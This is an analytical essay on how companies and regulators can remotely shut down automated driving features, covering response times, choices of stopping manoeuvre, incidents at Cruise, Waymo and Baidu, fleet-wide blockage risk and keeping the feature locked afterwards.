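If the map labels a motorway ramp as an ordinary street, the taxi will pass its own position check there, because the check uses the same map. A road closure can cause a similar error if the map was correct yesterday but hasn't been updated. Weather is harder to measure than position. A camera can detect heavy rain, but it may not distinguish a wet road from an icy one, and when fog thickens slowly, there is no clear moment when conditions change. A sensor fault changes the limits, so a taxi whose radar has lost half its range may be safe on a street at 30 km/h but unsafe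 at 50 km/h.

In other cases the feature should never have started. For example, the carmaker's motorway feature might activate at an owner's request on a dual carriageway with cyclists and level junctions. According to Sidley, the draft GTR requires immediate feedback on whether activation succeeded, but from that the owner would learn only that the feature is on.

A compromise proposal published by UNECE would reword the passage on operation outside the ODD in the draft guidance to the UN rules. The passage would refer to "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS", which matters for a car with two features because a road may suit only one of them. For a feature used outside its conditions, the proposal would correct the garbled "activates accepts activation" to "activates". It would also replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which describes most cases better, since a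 taxi caught in sudden fog has broken no rule. An added "or" would make clear that some of the listed situations are alternatives.

A vehicle can leave its service area without leaving its ODD. Under another proposal published by UNECE, a manufacturer might not have to change the ODD to operate in a new area, as long as the area falls within the existing ODD and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. A taxi that drives two streets beyond its permitted district may therefore still be inside its ODD, unless the manufacturer made the district boundary part of the ODD. The company may still have to stop the taxi because its permit doesn't cover those streets, but there, unlike on the motorway, it can expect the feature to find a reasonable place to stop.

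### A second barrier

Normally the vehicle detects that it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD) and falls back by itself. *Operational Design Domain*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a vehicle that moves to a nearby roadside car park and waits there. This requires the system to compare actual conditions with the ODD continuously.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, class unnoticed driving outside the ODD as "fail-unsafe". The feature may seem to drive well, but nobody can assume that it would reach an MRC if something else failed. They also point out that a vehicle near a limit may cross it repeatedly. If the limit were 90% humidity, for example, a taxi on a damp evening could leave and re-enter its ODD many times in one trip. Operators who receive an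 alert for each crossing will soon ignore alerts, so the control centre should wait until the condition has lasted a second or two. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 14 metres during each second of waiting.

Remote termination is the second barrier, for when a vehicle fails to detect that it has left its design domain. It depends on the control centre detecting the exit. Suppose vehicles miss 1 exit in 100 and the control centre misses 1 in 10. If the two fail independently, both miss only 1 exit in 1,000. But if the centre checks positions against the same faulty map that the taxi used, it will miss every exit that the map caused. The company should therefore use a road map from another supplier, along with public weather warnings and closure notices, and treat calls from passengers and the police as alerts.

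### From alert to recovery

Wolf and colleagues developed a control-centre framework that includes a detailed sequence of tasks for the people involved. They collected operators' tasks from 21 publications and studied safety drivers' work at two sites through training documents, interviews and route visits. Experts in teleoperation, fleet operation, mobile communications and vehicle testing then helped them put the tasks in order.

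In the resulting scheme, a fleet manager who sees unexpected behaviour that the vehicle has not reported asks a remote operator to examine it. The operator connects, watches the vehicle while it drives itself and, if necessary, triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre. The ADS remains active after the vehicle stops, and the operator can then let it continue, give it an alternative manoeuvre or deactivate it. If the vehicle can't continue, a field operator goes to it and removes it from traffic.

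The table applies this sequence to a taxi travelling at 50 km/h. The delays are invented because Wolf and colleagues leave response times to be defined and tested in practice.

| Step | Who acts | Delay in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The server raises an alert, or a passenger or police officer calls; the fleet manager passes it to a remote operator | 3 seconds |
| Confirm | The remote operator, using the cameras and the position | 4 seconds |
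| Choose the command | The remote operator | 2 seconds |
| Stop | The network delivers the command; the vehicle checks it, locks the feature and starts the manoeuvre | 1 second to take effect, then about 5 seconds of braking |
| Protect people | The operator speaks to the passengers and switches on the hazard lights; the fleet manager calls the police | Starts before the braking and lasts until recovery |
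| Secure the vehicle | The vehicle applies its parking brake; the operator checks the lock and the final position | A few seconds |
| Recover it | A field operator or tow crew, with police protection on a fast road | About 45 minutes |

A taxi at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so it travels about 139 metres in the ten seconds between the alert and the command taking effect. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes another 32 metres, so the taxi stops about 171 metres after the alert. The stray taxi on the motorway, at 100 km/h, travels 278 metres before the command takes effect and another 129 metres while braking. If the server checks positions only every five seconds, a taxi at 50 km/h may also have driven up to 69 metres outside its ODD before any alert.

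People spend nine of the ten seconds noticing, checking and deciding. A network delay of 250 milliseconds adds only 3.5 metres of travel, so a faster network would hardly help. The company would save more time by opening the video and map together with the alert.

Some companies may take longer than ten seconds. US Senator Markey (2026), who had investigated the industry's remote assistance, told NHTSA in March that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote operators vary widely.

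The operator needs both the camera video and the satellite position, because either can be misleading. The position may place a taxi on an elevated motorway when it is on the street underneath, and video of three lanes of fast traffic could come from either road. The video is also slightly delayed. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay means the taxi is about 7 metres ahead of where the operator sees it.

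In a city, the server could order the taxi to slow to 30 km/h as soon as it raises the alert, while the operator is still checking. If the order takes a second to arrive and the taxi then slows gently, it covers about 97 metres in the ten seconds instead of 139, and needs another 12 metres to stop. A false alarm then delays the passenger by a few seconds. The same rule would be dangerous on a motorway, where the taxi could slow to 30 km/h in front of a lorry.

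Choosing the command is harder than confirming the alert. If the taxi is coping with the traffic and an exit is 400 metres ahead, the operator may reasonably let it leave the motorway before terminating the feature. If it is driving towards people working behind cones, it has to stop immediately. Wolf and colleagues' scheme has no locked state, so the company has to add one. Otherwise, an operator on the next shift could find an apparently working taxi on the hard shoulder and send it back into traffic.

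The operator needs to speak to passengers before the braking starts, at least to tell them to keep their seat belts on. Wolf and colleagues want both the remote operator and the fleet manager to be able to open and close the doors for an evacuation. On a motorway, the doors on the traffic side should stay shut. The fleet manager should meanwhile ask the police or the road authority to close the lane, since hazard lights give little protection on a fast road at night.

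The field operator should drive the taxi away manually or have it towed, even if the feature seems to work, because the taxi may take another ramp until an engineer knows why it took this one.

### When the stop is outside the design as well

The command to the stray taxi starts a fallback, which the feature must carry out on a motorway, outside its design conditions. Wolf and colleagues assume that every fallback ends safely, but that assumption is weakest in this situation.

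Brettin and colleagues examine a closely related problem, in which a remote operator is guiding an automated vehicle through a construction site that it cannot handle alone and the connection fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the ADS still needs help, so nobody can predict what the vehicle will do. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

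They propose to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an MRC without any connection, preferably using an on-board system dedicated to that task. In their example, both the ADS and the remote operator can handle a dry motorway at up to 80 km/h, only the remote operator can handle rain, and neither can handle snow. An authority might then permit the route in summer and refuse it in winter. The rule would also prevent a company from relying on remote operation for everything its ADS cannot do. An operator could drive the stray taxi home remotely only if the taxi could stop safely on a motorway by itself if the link failed.

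The proposal's advantage is that nobody needs to prove that a mobile network will never fail, which is probably impossible. But Brettin and colleagues present only a concept, without an experiment. They do not design the dedicated system, and they accept that it would itself amount to a Level 4 system, because it has no driver to fall back on. ISO 23793-1, an international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, takes the opposite approach by placing the manoeuvre inside the ADS. One of the paper's authors works for Vay, which operates remotely driven vehicles. Vay could have an interest in opposing or supporting the rule, since it would restrict where the company may drive but also spare it from having to guarantee its connection.

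Manufacturers can use the argument without building the new system. They should test the stop command just outside the ODD as well as inside it, starting with the places a vehicle is most likely to stray into. For a city taxi, those are motorway ramps and the first kilometre after them.

Brettin and colleagues reject plain braking as a general fallback. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it, using various braking rates and reaction times. They found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the front car braked no harder than a human driver would. An emergency stop that overrides the ADS therefore makes sense only when continuing is clearly worse, for example when the taxi is driving the wrong way.

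### What police and firefighters can do

A police officer beside the taxi cannot send the termination command, but can call the company, speak to an operator through the car or take the wheel. California has the most detailed rules on this, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates their emergency-response provisions to 1 July 2026. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They must also provide training, a two-way communication link and access to a manual override, and must update their first-responder plans every year, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

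An officer beside a stationary car can reasonably wait 30 seconds for the company to answer the phone. A taxi moving at 50 km/h travels 417 metres in that time, and the officer still has to explain which taxi it is. For a moving vehicle, the company's own monitoring has to detect the problem faster than an officer can report it by phone.

Firefighters sometimes need to make a vehicle safe without waiting for anyone else. Waymo and the GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, offer a free online course on approaching Waymo's cars, getting trapped passengers out and disconnecting the battery. Disconnecting the battery will keep the car from driving off, but it may also cut the hazard lights and the link to the operator, so it is best reserved for crashes and fires.

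An officer can sometimes move a taxi that is blocking the road by driving it away. In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting and inched forward without clearing the road. An officer appeared to talk to the company through the car's external speaker, then got in and drove it away, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The head of the local ambulance service said that crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the delay had affected any patient. The method worked because the car had a steering wheel and an officer happened to be free to drive it, which can't be counted on at a shooting.

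On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about what its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented several cases of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison told developers to put their resources into fixing the problem at once. He said NHTSA would hold meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against any that did not address significant safety concerns.

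The letter is a warning and creates no new legal duty. It gives no incident counts, names no company and sets no standard for how quickly a vehicle must clear a scene. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that the letter was clearly aimed at Waymo, which then operated driverless vehicles in 11 American cities. More specific federal requirements may follow, because NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* states that the agency has begun work on performance standards and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

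Morrison also called the failure to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and said that such scenes are not rare edge cases. This makes it hard for a company to place them outside the ODD and have its taxis stop when they encounter one. A taxi that stops in front of a fire engine complies with its ODD but still causes the kind of obstruction that NHTSA complained about.

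### Moving a stopped vehicle out of the way

Once its automated driving feature is locked, a taxi cannot move by itself and may block an ambulance. The operator should therefore check where a stationary taxi is standing first. If it is on a junction and the feature can still be trusted to drive a few metres, the operator should move it off the junction before locking the feature.

An officer must still be able to drive a locked taxi away manually, so the lock must not disable the steering, pedals or gear selector. A taxi without a steering wheel has to be towed or pushed, so the operator needs a way to release its parking brake remotely when someone at the scene asks.

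Remote driving is the remaining possibility. Wolf and colleagues left it out of the German version of their scheme because German law prohibited it at the time. Germany has since adopted an ordinance, dated July 2025, that permits remotely driven vehicles. Brettin and colleagues note, however, that it does not explicitly address Level 4 vehicles.

The objection to remote driving without a safe fallback is much weaker at walking pace. At 5 km/h, a taxi needs about 30 centimetres to brake to a stop. Even if it takes half a second to detect that the link has failed, it travels only about a metre before stopping. Braking is therefore an adequate fallback at this speed, provided that someone at the scene keeps people clear of the car. A company could offer remote driving at that speed to clear a road while keeping the automated feature locked.

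Brettin and colleagues suggest that driving outside the permitted conditions might be acceptable when it reduces harm from another cause, such as imminent danger to a passenger, though they say such cases need further study. A taxi stopped on a level crossing with a train approaching is a clear case. The operator should move it by any means that works, without needing a second person's approval.

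## Stopping at once, pulling over or finishing the journey

A taxi that receives the termination command while travelling at 50 km/h locks its automated driving feature but still has to end the drive. It can stop where it is, pull over, drive to a car park, hand control to a person or finish the passenger's journey first. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the feature and where the taxi is.

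A fault in braking or perception is a reason not to drive on, because every extra kilometre adds to the risk of injury. When a feature is withdrawn for legal or precautionary reasons, there may be no such risk. If a permit lapses at midnight but the software is sound, stopping 800 taxis in the road creates a new danger.

### The choices for a moving vehicle

| Response | What still has to work | Faults it suits | Main danger |
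|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in lane | Loss of the view to the side or of reliable steering | A vehicle behind runs into it |
| Pull over | The view to the side and behind, and steering | Faults that do not affect a lane change | It hits someone while moving across |
| Drive to a chosen safe place | Most of the feature, for a few kilometres | Faults that appear only in conditions the route can avoid | The fault has more time to do harm |
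| Hand over to a fallback user | A person who is ready, and a sound handover | Almost any software fault | The person responds late or badly |
| Finish the journey, then lock | The whole feature | Legal or precautionary withdrawal | The fault is worse than the company thought |

Stopping in lane relies least on the faulty system. It makes most sense on a slow street when an automated taxi can no longer detect what is beside it, because drivers behind can stop in time and the taxi could hit a passing cyclist if it pulled over.

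Pulling over is usually better where there is a hard shoulder or a clear kerb, but the fault can affect where it is safe to do so. The carmaker's motorway feature misjudges lorries merging from slip roads. A car that pulls onto the hard shoulder just before a slip road joins would cross the path of those lorries, so it should pull over only well away from a junction.

Driving to a chosen safe place is suitable when the company can plan a route that avoids the conditions that trigger the fault. For example, taxis that mishandle construction zones could drive to a depot along streets without roadworks. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different kinds of degradation, so that a vehicle with a minor fault does not have to respond as if it had lost its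 brakes.

Handing control to a person is the best choice for most private cars, if that person is ready. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the UN rules on this handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system would gradually reduce its control as the person took over, and could increase it again if the car responded unsafely. If the person was still not suitably engaged by the end of the time allowed, the system would have to bring the car to a minimal risk condition (MRC).

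The same proposals would let the system resume driving if the user had asked for the handover and then failed to complete it. A remote termination should not allow that, because the car would continue the journey using a feature that the carmaker wants turned off. The gradual handover also depends partly on the faulty software, so the carmaker has to check that the fault cannot affect the handover.

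Finishing the journey causes the least disruption, and the passenger may not notice the shutdown. It is a poor choice after a security breach, because an intruder could act during the remaining minutes. The company also has to make sure the journey ends in a legal parking space, since a taxi that locks itself while double-parked outside the passenger's home would still obstruct the road.

### What the UN texts settle

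Apart from the provision on termination itself, the UN texts leave much of this choice to the manufacturer. UNECE's proposed guidance on end states explains that the driving requirements set out when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), but not how it gets there or what the end state must be. Under the guidance, the vehicle should finish fully stopped with its parking brake on, and might also switch on its hazard lights. Examples of how it could reach an MRC include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

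These examples range from a few seconds of braking to several kilometres of driving. None involves continuing to the passenger's destination. They don't rule it out, but a manufacturer that wants its taxis to finish their journeys would have to justify that choice in its safety case. A vehicle may drive slowly on its way to a minimal risk condition, but it must stop to reach one.

A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists remote termination among the reasons for a minimal risk condition (MRC), along with collisions, faults, failed handovers and departures from the operational design domain. It leaves open how to define an MRC and how to assess its risk. The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe place to stop, as SAE pointed out in a proposal published by UNECE. A manufacturer that stops its cars in a live lane and one that drives them to the next exit could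 therefore both claim to comply.

China's GB 44721:2026 is more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Both must switch on their hazard lights.

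Such a ranking works when the vehicle has detected what has failed. In a remote termination, the company often knows about a fault that the vehicle has not detected. A taxi with a hidden perception fault would register no problem and choose the most demanding manoeuvre available. The termination command should therefore state which manoeuvres the vehicle may use, for example "stop without changing lane" or "park within ten minutes".

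The British guidance *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (BSI, 2025) recommends choosing the option with the lowest overall risk, based on the event that triggers the stop, the risk of the manoeuvre and the risk of the place where the vehicle ends up. *Removing risk from AV manoeuvres* (Uncrewed Systems Technology) gives the common example of a car whose core system fails on a motorway, which might pull over or continue at a lower speed.

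The guide excludes manoeuvres commanded by an external agent, such as a safety enforcement agency, so it probably doesn't cover a stop that an authority orders directly. It is less clear whether the guide also excludes a command from the vehicle's own company, especially because the second version added human requests for a minimal risk event. A company can use the method in either case.

An assessor also needs a way to judge a poor stopping place. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the attainable minimal risk condition (MRC), which the vehicle can reach within the limits of its automated driving system, from the expected MRC, which it should reach if the system did not limit it. Suppose a car on a motorway stops in a live lane beside an empty hard shoulder because its software cannot change lane safely. It has reached its attainable MRC but not the expected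 one. The carmaker should be held responsible for that difference, since neither the road nor the rest of the car prevented a better stop.

### A test for driving on

A simple comparison helps to choose between stopping and finishing the journey. Let h be the expected harm per kilometre from the fault, d the distance left, s the expected harm per minute while the vehicle stands where it stopped, and t the minutes until someone clears it. Finishing is safer when

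h × d < s × t.

The numbers below are invented. The fault causes 5 injuries per million km, and recovery takes 45 minutes. The stopped taxi causes 0.1 injuries per million minutes on a quiet street, 20 in a live motorway lane and 1 on the hard shoulder. The results are expected injuries per million such decisions.

| Where the taxi would stop | Driving on (h × d) | Stopping (s × t) | Safer choice |
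|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, 4 km from the destination | 5 × 4 = 20 | 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 | Stop |
| Live motorway lane, 12 km from the destination | 5 × 12 = 60 | 20 × 45 = 900 | Drive on |
| Hard shoulder, 12 km from the destination | 5 × 12 = 60 | 1 × 45 = 45 | Stop |

On the motorway, a third option, driving to the next exit and stopping on a quiet street, is better than both. If the exit is 3 km away, this gives 15 + 4.5, or 19.5, injuries per million. The company should therefore apply the test to every reachable stopping place, not only to the two extremes.

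The company will rarely know h well, but it can calculate the value of h above which stopping is safer. In the live motorway lane, that threshold is about one injury per 13,000 km. Few faults are that dangerous, although a complete loss of forward vision would be. On the quiet street, the threshold is about one injury per 890,000 km. The suspected rate is much higher, so the taxi should stop there even if engineers have overestimated the rate by a factor of four.

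The test omits the risk of the stopping manoeuvre. If braking sharply on the quiet street injures someone once in 50,000 stops, that adds 20 injuries per million to the 4.5, and driving on becomes slightly safer. If a gentle stop adds only 5, stopping is still safer. The company may therefore gain more from improving how its taxis stop than from refining its estimate of the fault.

The harm is also spread unevenly along the route, although the test assumes otherwise. If the fault appears only at junctions, the last kilometre before a city destination may be more dangerous than the ten before it. The value of s also has to include harm to people who never come near the taxi, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance that cannot get past it. A security breach has no steady rate of harm per kilometre, because an intruder can choose when to cause a crash.

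In *Automated vehicles*, Wolfgang Kröger and Leon Brettin study the decision after the vehicle has stopped. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and follow five of them through branching scenarios, worked out in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. They conclude that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time, and may still be unacceptable. An operator may then have to choose between two dangerous options, leaving the car where it is or moving it.

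A motorway traffic lane is usually considered an unsafe place to stop, so the operator has a strong reason to get the car to the shoulder or back into traffic. But a damaged car might swerve into the next lane, the connection might fail halfway, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. On urban and rural roads, the speed difference between a stopped car and other traffic is smaller and stopped cars are more common, which usually gives the operator more time.

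Their method produced no probabilities, and they call the risk levels in their comparison illustrative. The work is most useful for the combinations of events it identifies. They also propose a practical remedy, which is for the manufacturer to consider removing a road from the ODD if a car could not stop acceptably there, even if it can drive there. For termination, this means checking in advance where a vehicle could stop if it received the command.

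### A pullover after a collision

Pulling over can be the worst choice after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that has since closed. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, released by Cruise (2024), the robotaxi hit the woman, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over.

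The car at first stopped after detecting the woman, according to Fortune (2024). But it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it is often sensible to clear the lane, and it began to pull over while she was pinned between its wheels. She suffered severe injuries.

The car selected the manoeuvre itself, without a termination command. But a vehicle that receives such a command also has to plan its own stop, so it could make the same mistake.

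Remote staff had little chance to intervene. According to notes from Cruise's review, one remote assistance operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the car, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. News that the car had moved spread through the company only at 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer posted findings from the remote assistance centre's technical data.

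The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, investigated the technical cause. Cruise and General Motors commissioned Quinn Emanuel, but its account of the dragging agrees with that of California's DMV, which suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The DMV said the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury to a pedestrian".

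It was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. One case is too few to estimate how often pulling over after a crash does more harm than staying still, but it shows how severe the harm can be. A vehicle can avoid this harm by not moving, so after any contact with a person, or any collision it cannot classify with confidence, it should stay where it is until someone has checked around and underneath it. A termination command that arrives during this time should lock the feature without starting a manoeuvre.

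The drawback of this rule is that most collisions are minor, and a taxi that waits after each one will block a lane. On a motorway, waiting is also dangerous. At the invented rate of 20 injuries per million minutes, a two-minute camera check adds 40 injuries per million stops, compared with 900 for a 45-minute wait. But cameras may not show the space under the car, so the operator should also ask passengers and bystanders before letting it move.

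### Three mass stoppages

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and Waymo taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote employee. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the Cyprus Mail, but they sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

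Suppose 20 employees answer requests from taxis and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day 10 requests arrive every minute and are answered quickly. If a power cut raises this to 50, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour 300 taxis are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer. A fleet-wide termination would produce the same surge, so a taxi ordered to end its drive should be able to do so without sending a request.

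Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More remote staff would help with a short surge in requests, but making vehicles less reliant on those staff would help even if the control centre also failed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom suggested in October 2026 that the UN group might develop requirements for how a system performs when it does not receive expected remote support.

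San Francisco had a second stoppage on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks. Several automated vehicles stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery power, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Congestion trapped shuttle buses and delayed tow trucks, so some of the stalled vehicles took three to four hours to remove.

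Delays like that can change the result of the test. In the quiet-street example, stopping was safer because recovery took only 45 minutes. After 200 minutes, the stopped taxi has caused as much expected harm as driving the remaining 4 km would have. A company that uses its normal recovery time for t will therefore stop vehicles too often on nights when crews cannot reach them.

Daniel Lurie, the city's mayor, wrote to California's transportation secretary after the fireworks. According to CBS News, Lurie asked the state to make companies keep stalled vehicles out of traffic lanes, change their routes and service as an emergency unfolds, give the city live data on their fleets, and show in tests that their cars can cope with big public gatherings.

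After a termination, ambulance controllers need a map of the stopped taxis, which live data would give them. The demand to keep lanes clear needs an exception for collisions. If companies are penalised for every blocked lane, they will have a reason to make their vehicles pull over whenever they can, even after a collision like the one in 2023.

The largest of the three stoppages happened in Wuhan, in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police.

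FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose taxi stopped just after a turn. The screen said to stay inside with the seat belt on and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out. A commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), describes passengers stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours and several rear-end crashes with the stationary cars.

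According to the commentary, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a strategy of stopping in place. That fits what the employee told the passenger, but it is not an official finding. Apollo Go had not published the cause by early September, so it is unknown whether anyone or anything sent the cars a stop command. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so the reported number of stalled cars is about a tenth of the fleet. The other cars may have been parked or kept their connection.

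If the commentary is right, the cars stopped on a ring road just as they would have on a side street. Their software could apparently still drive, so many of them could probably have left the ring road first. China's new standard seems to require something closer to that. According to the commentary, the standard's final draft, completed in June, requires a system to carry out a reasonable strategy by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

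### Why many stopped vehicles differ from one

Drivers on a two-lane road can pass one stopped car if the other lane is clear, but two stopped cars side by side block the road. The chance of this grows much faster than the number of stopped cars, because any stopped car in one lane could be beside any stopped car in the other.

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated a cyberattack that disables many cars at the same time. They modelled drivers following and overtaking one another on a three-lane road, then stopped some of the cars at random. Traffic either kept moving slowly or stopped altogether, with almost nothing in between. The number of disabled cars per kilometre determined which happened, regardless of how many other cars were on the road.

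They then derived a formula for the chance that disabled cars block every lane. On a road of length L with ℓ lanes and ρ disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, it is

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ).

In this formula, s is the smallest gap between two cars in neighbouring lanes that still lets a third car weave between them, set at 14 metres. It is unrelated to the s in the earlier test, which was a harm rate. For two lanes, (s/L) × (2 − s/L) is the chance that a pair of disabled cars, one in each lane, leaves too small a gap, and (Lρ)² is the number of such pairs.

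The formula gives these results for a road 1 km long:

| Disabled cars in each lane | Chance that both lanes of a two-lane road are blocked | Chance that all lanes of a three-lane road are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |

With six times as many cars, a complete blockage of the two-lane road is about 23 times as likely. A single car is enough to block a one-lane street. Vivek and colleagues also tested the formula on recorded positions of cars in American traffic, and it again predicted the blockages closely.

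The researchers applied the formula to every street in Manhattan and found that the network breaks up at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane. Below about 10, people could still reach a hospital or fire station from almost any junction. Above 20, nearly every road was blocked. With 2,500 or fewer disabled cars across the island, over 95% of road links stayed open, but in one random run, 2,500 cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in a neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

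Even if all 800 moving taxis in the example fleet stopped in traffic, they would not split the road network of a city like Manhattan into disconnected parts. They could still close a district, because taxis gather where passengers are. About 100 stopped cars caused serious congestion in Wuhan, a much larger city, apparently because many of them were on its main ring roads. The model's city-wide threshold therefore does not show how many taxis a company can safely stop. It accounts only for complete blockages, not for slow queues or rear-end crashes.

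The model also assumes that cars stop at random, but a company can prevent this. If all its taxis stop in the lane nearest the kerb, the other lane of a two-lane road stays open however many taxis stop. Taxis that reach a parking space block no traffic, but the spaces may run out. Kröger and Brettin analyse only single private cars in *Automated vehicles*, and they warn that a fleet may not find enough room on the shoulder for several vehicles.

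Stopping many vehicles also makes each one harder to recover. In the test, both s and t rise with the number of stopped vehicles, because crews have more vehicles to collect and must get through worse traffic. A company that works out the best choice for a single taxi and sends the same instruction to 800 will therefore underestimate the harm. The UN rules contain a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and the expert group revised its guidance on that provision in May 2026. A manufacturer would do well to include a fleet-wide stop when it shows how its vehicles comply.

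### Staggering the stops

A company can reduce these effects by stopping its taxis in groups. If it divides the 800 moving taxis into five groups of 160 and stops one group every two minutes, the last group stops after eight minutes, and the average taxi drives for four minutes longer than if they had all stopped at once. At the fleet's 417 km a minute, that adds at most 1,700 km of driving.

If a fault injures someone once per 2 million km, the extra driving adds about 0.0008 expected injuries. Stopping all 800 taxis at once causes 0.08 expected injuries if one in every 10,000 stops injures someone, as in the earlier calculation. Staggering the stops is therefore worthwhile if it makes them just 1% safer. For the worse fault in the table above, with one injury per 200,000 km, it has to make them about 10% safer. That still seems achievable if the groups keep stopped taxis apart, but the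 company could check by simulating simultaneous and staggered stops on its own map.

The taxis could instead all finish their trips. With 20-minute trips, the average taxi has ten minutes left, so the fleet drives another 4,200 km. The expected harm is 0.002 injuries for the milder fault and 0.02 for the worse one, both well below the 0.08 expected from stopping at once. Stopping at once is safer only if the fault injures someone more often than about once per 52,000 km, assuming that all the taxis can park safely at the end.

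Taxis vary widely around these averages, so the company should not form the groups at random. A taxi on a quiet street with an empty kerb can stop in the first group. One in a tunnel or outside a fire station should drive clear of it before stopping, unless its brakes or perception are faulty. On a two-lane road with twelve taxis in a kilometre, stopping only four and sending the rest on to other streets cuts the chance of a complete blockage from 64% to 11%.

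Stopping the taxis in groups carries a risk. If the company has misjudged the fault, the last group spends eight more minutes on the road with it. Taxis may also lose their connection while they wait their turn, or have too little charge to wait at all. The command should therefore give each taxi a final stopping time, at which it stops without further contact. If someone is hurt in the meantime, the company can send a second command with a higher serial number to stop the remaining taxis at once.

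## Keeping the feature off and reactivating it

Once the last taxi has stopped or parked, the feature is locked on 2,000 vehicles and the company has a fault to repair. The feature must stay off until someone rescinds the termination, whether that takes a day or a year. It must not come back on because a mechanic changes a part, a network fails or a private car changes owners in the meantime.

### Events that could release the lock

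| Event | How the feature could come back | Design that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The computer loads "available" as its default | The computer reads the lock from permanent memory before it offers the feature |
| Lost connection | The vehicle treats silence from the server as permission | Only a signed rescission removes the lock |
| Battery change | Memory that needs power loses its contents | The lock is in memory that keeps its contents without power |
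| Software update | The update overwrites the settings, or a failed update restores an old copy of them | The lock is outside the area that updates replace |
| Repair | A new computer arrives from the parts store without the lock | New computers start locked and ask the server for the vehicle's status |
| Change of owner | A factory reset erases the lock along with the seller's data | The lock belongs to the vehicle, not to the owner's account |

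Repairs are probably the hardest case, because a workshop may replace the computer that stores the lock. Suppose this happens to one car in 200 each month, or 25 of the carmaker's 5,000 cars with the motorway feature. If the new computers arrive unlocked, about 150 cars will have the faulty feature back after six months, although nobody decided to release it.

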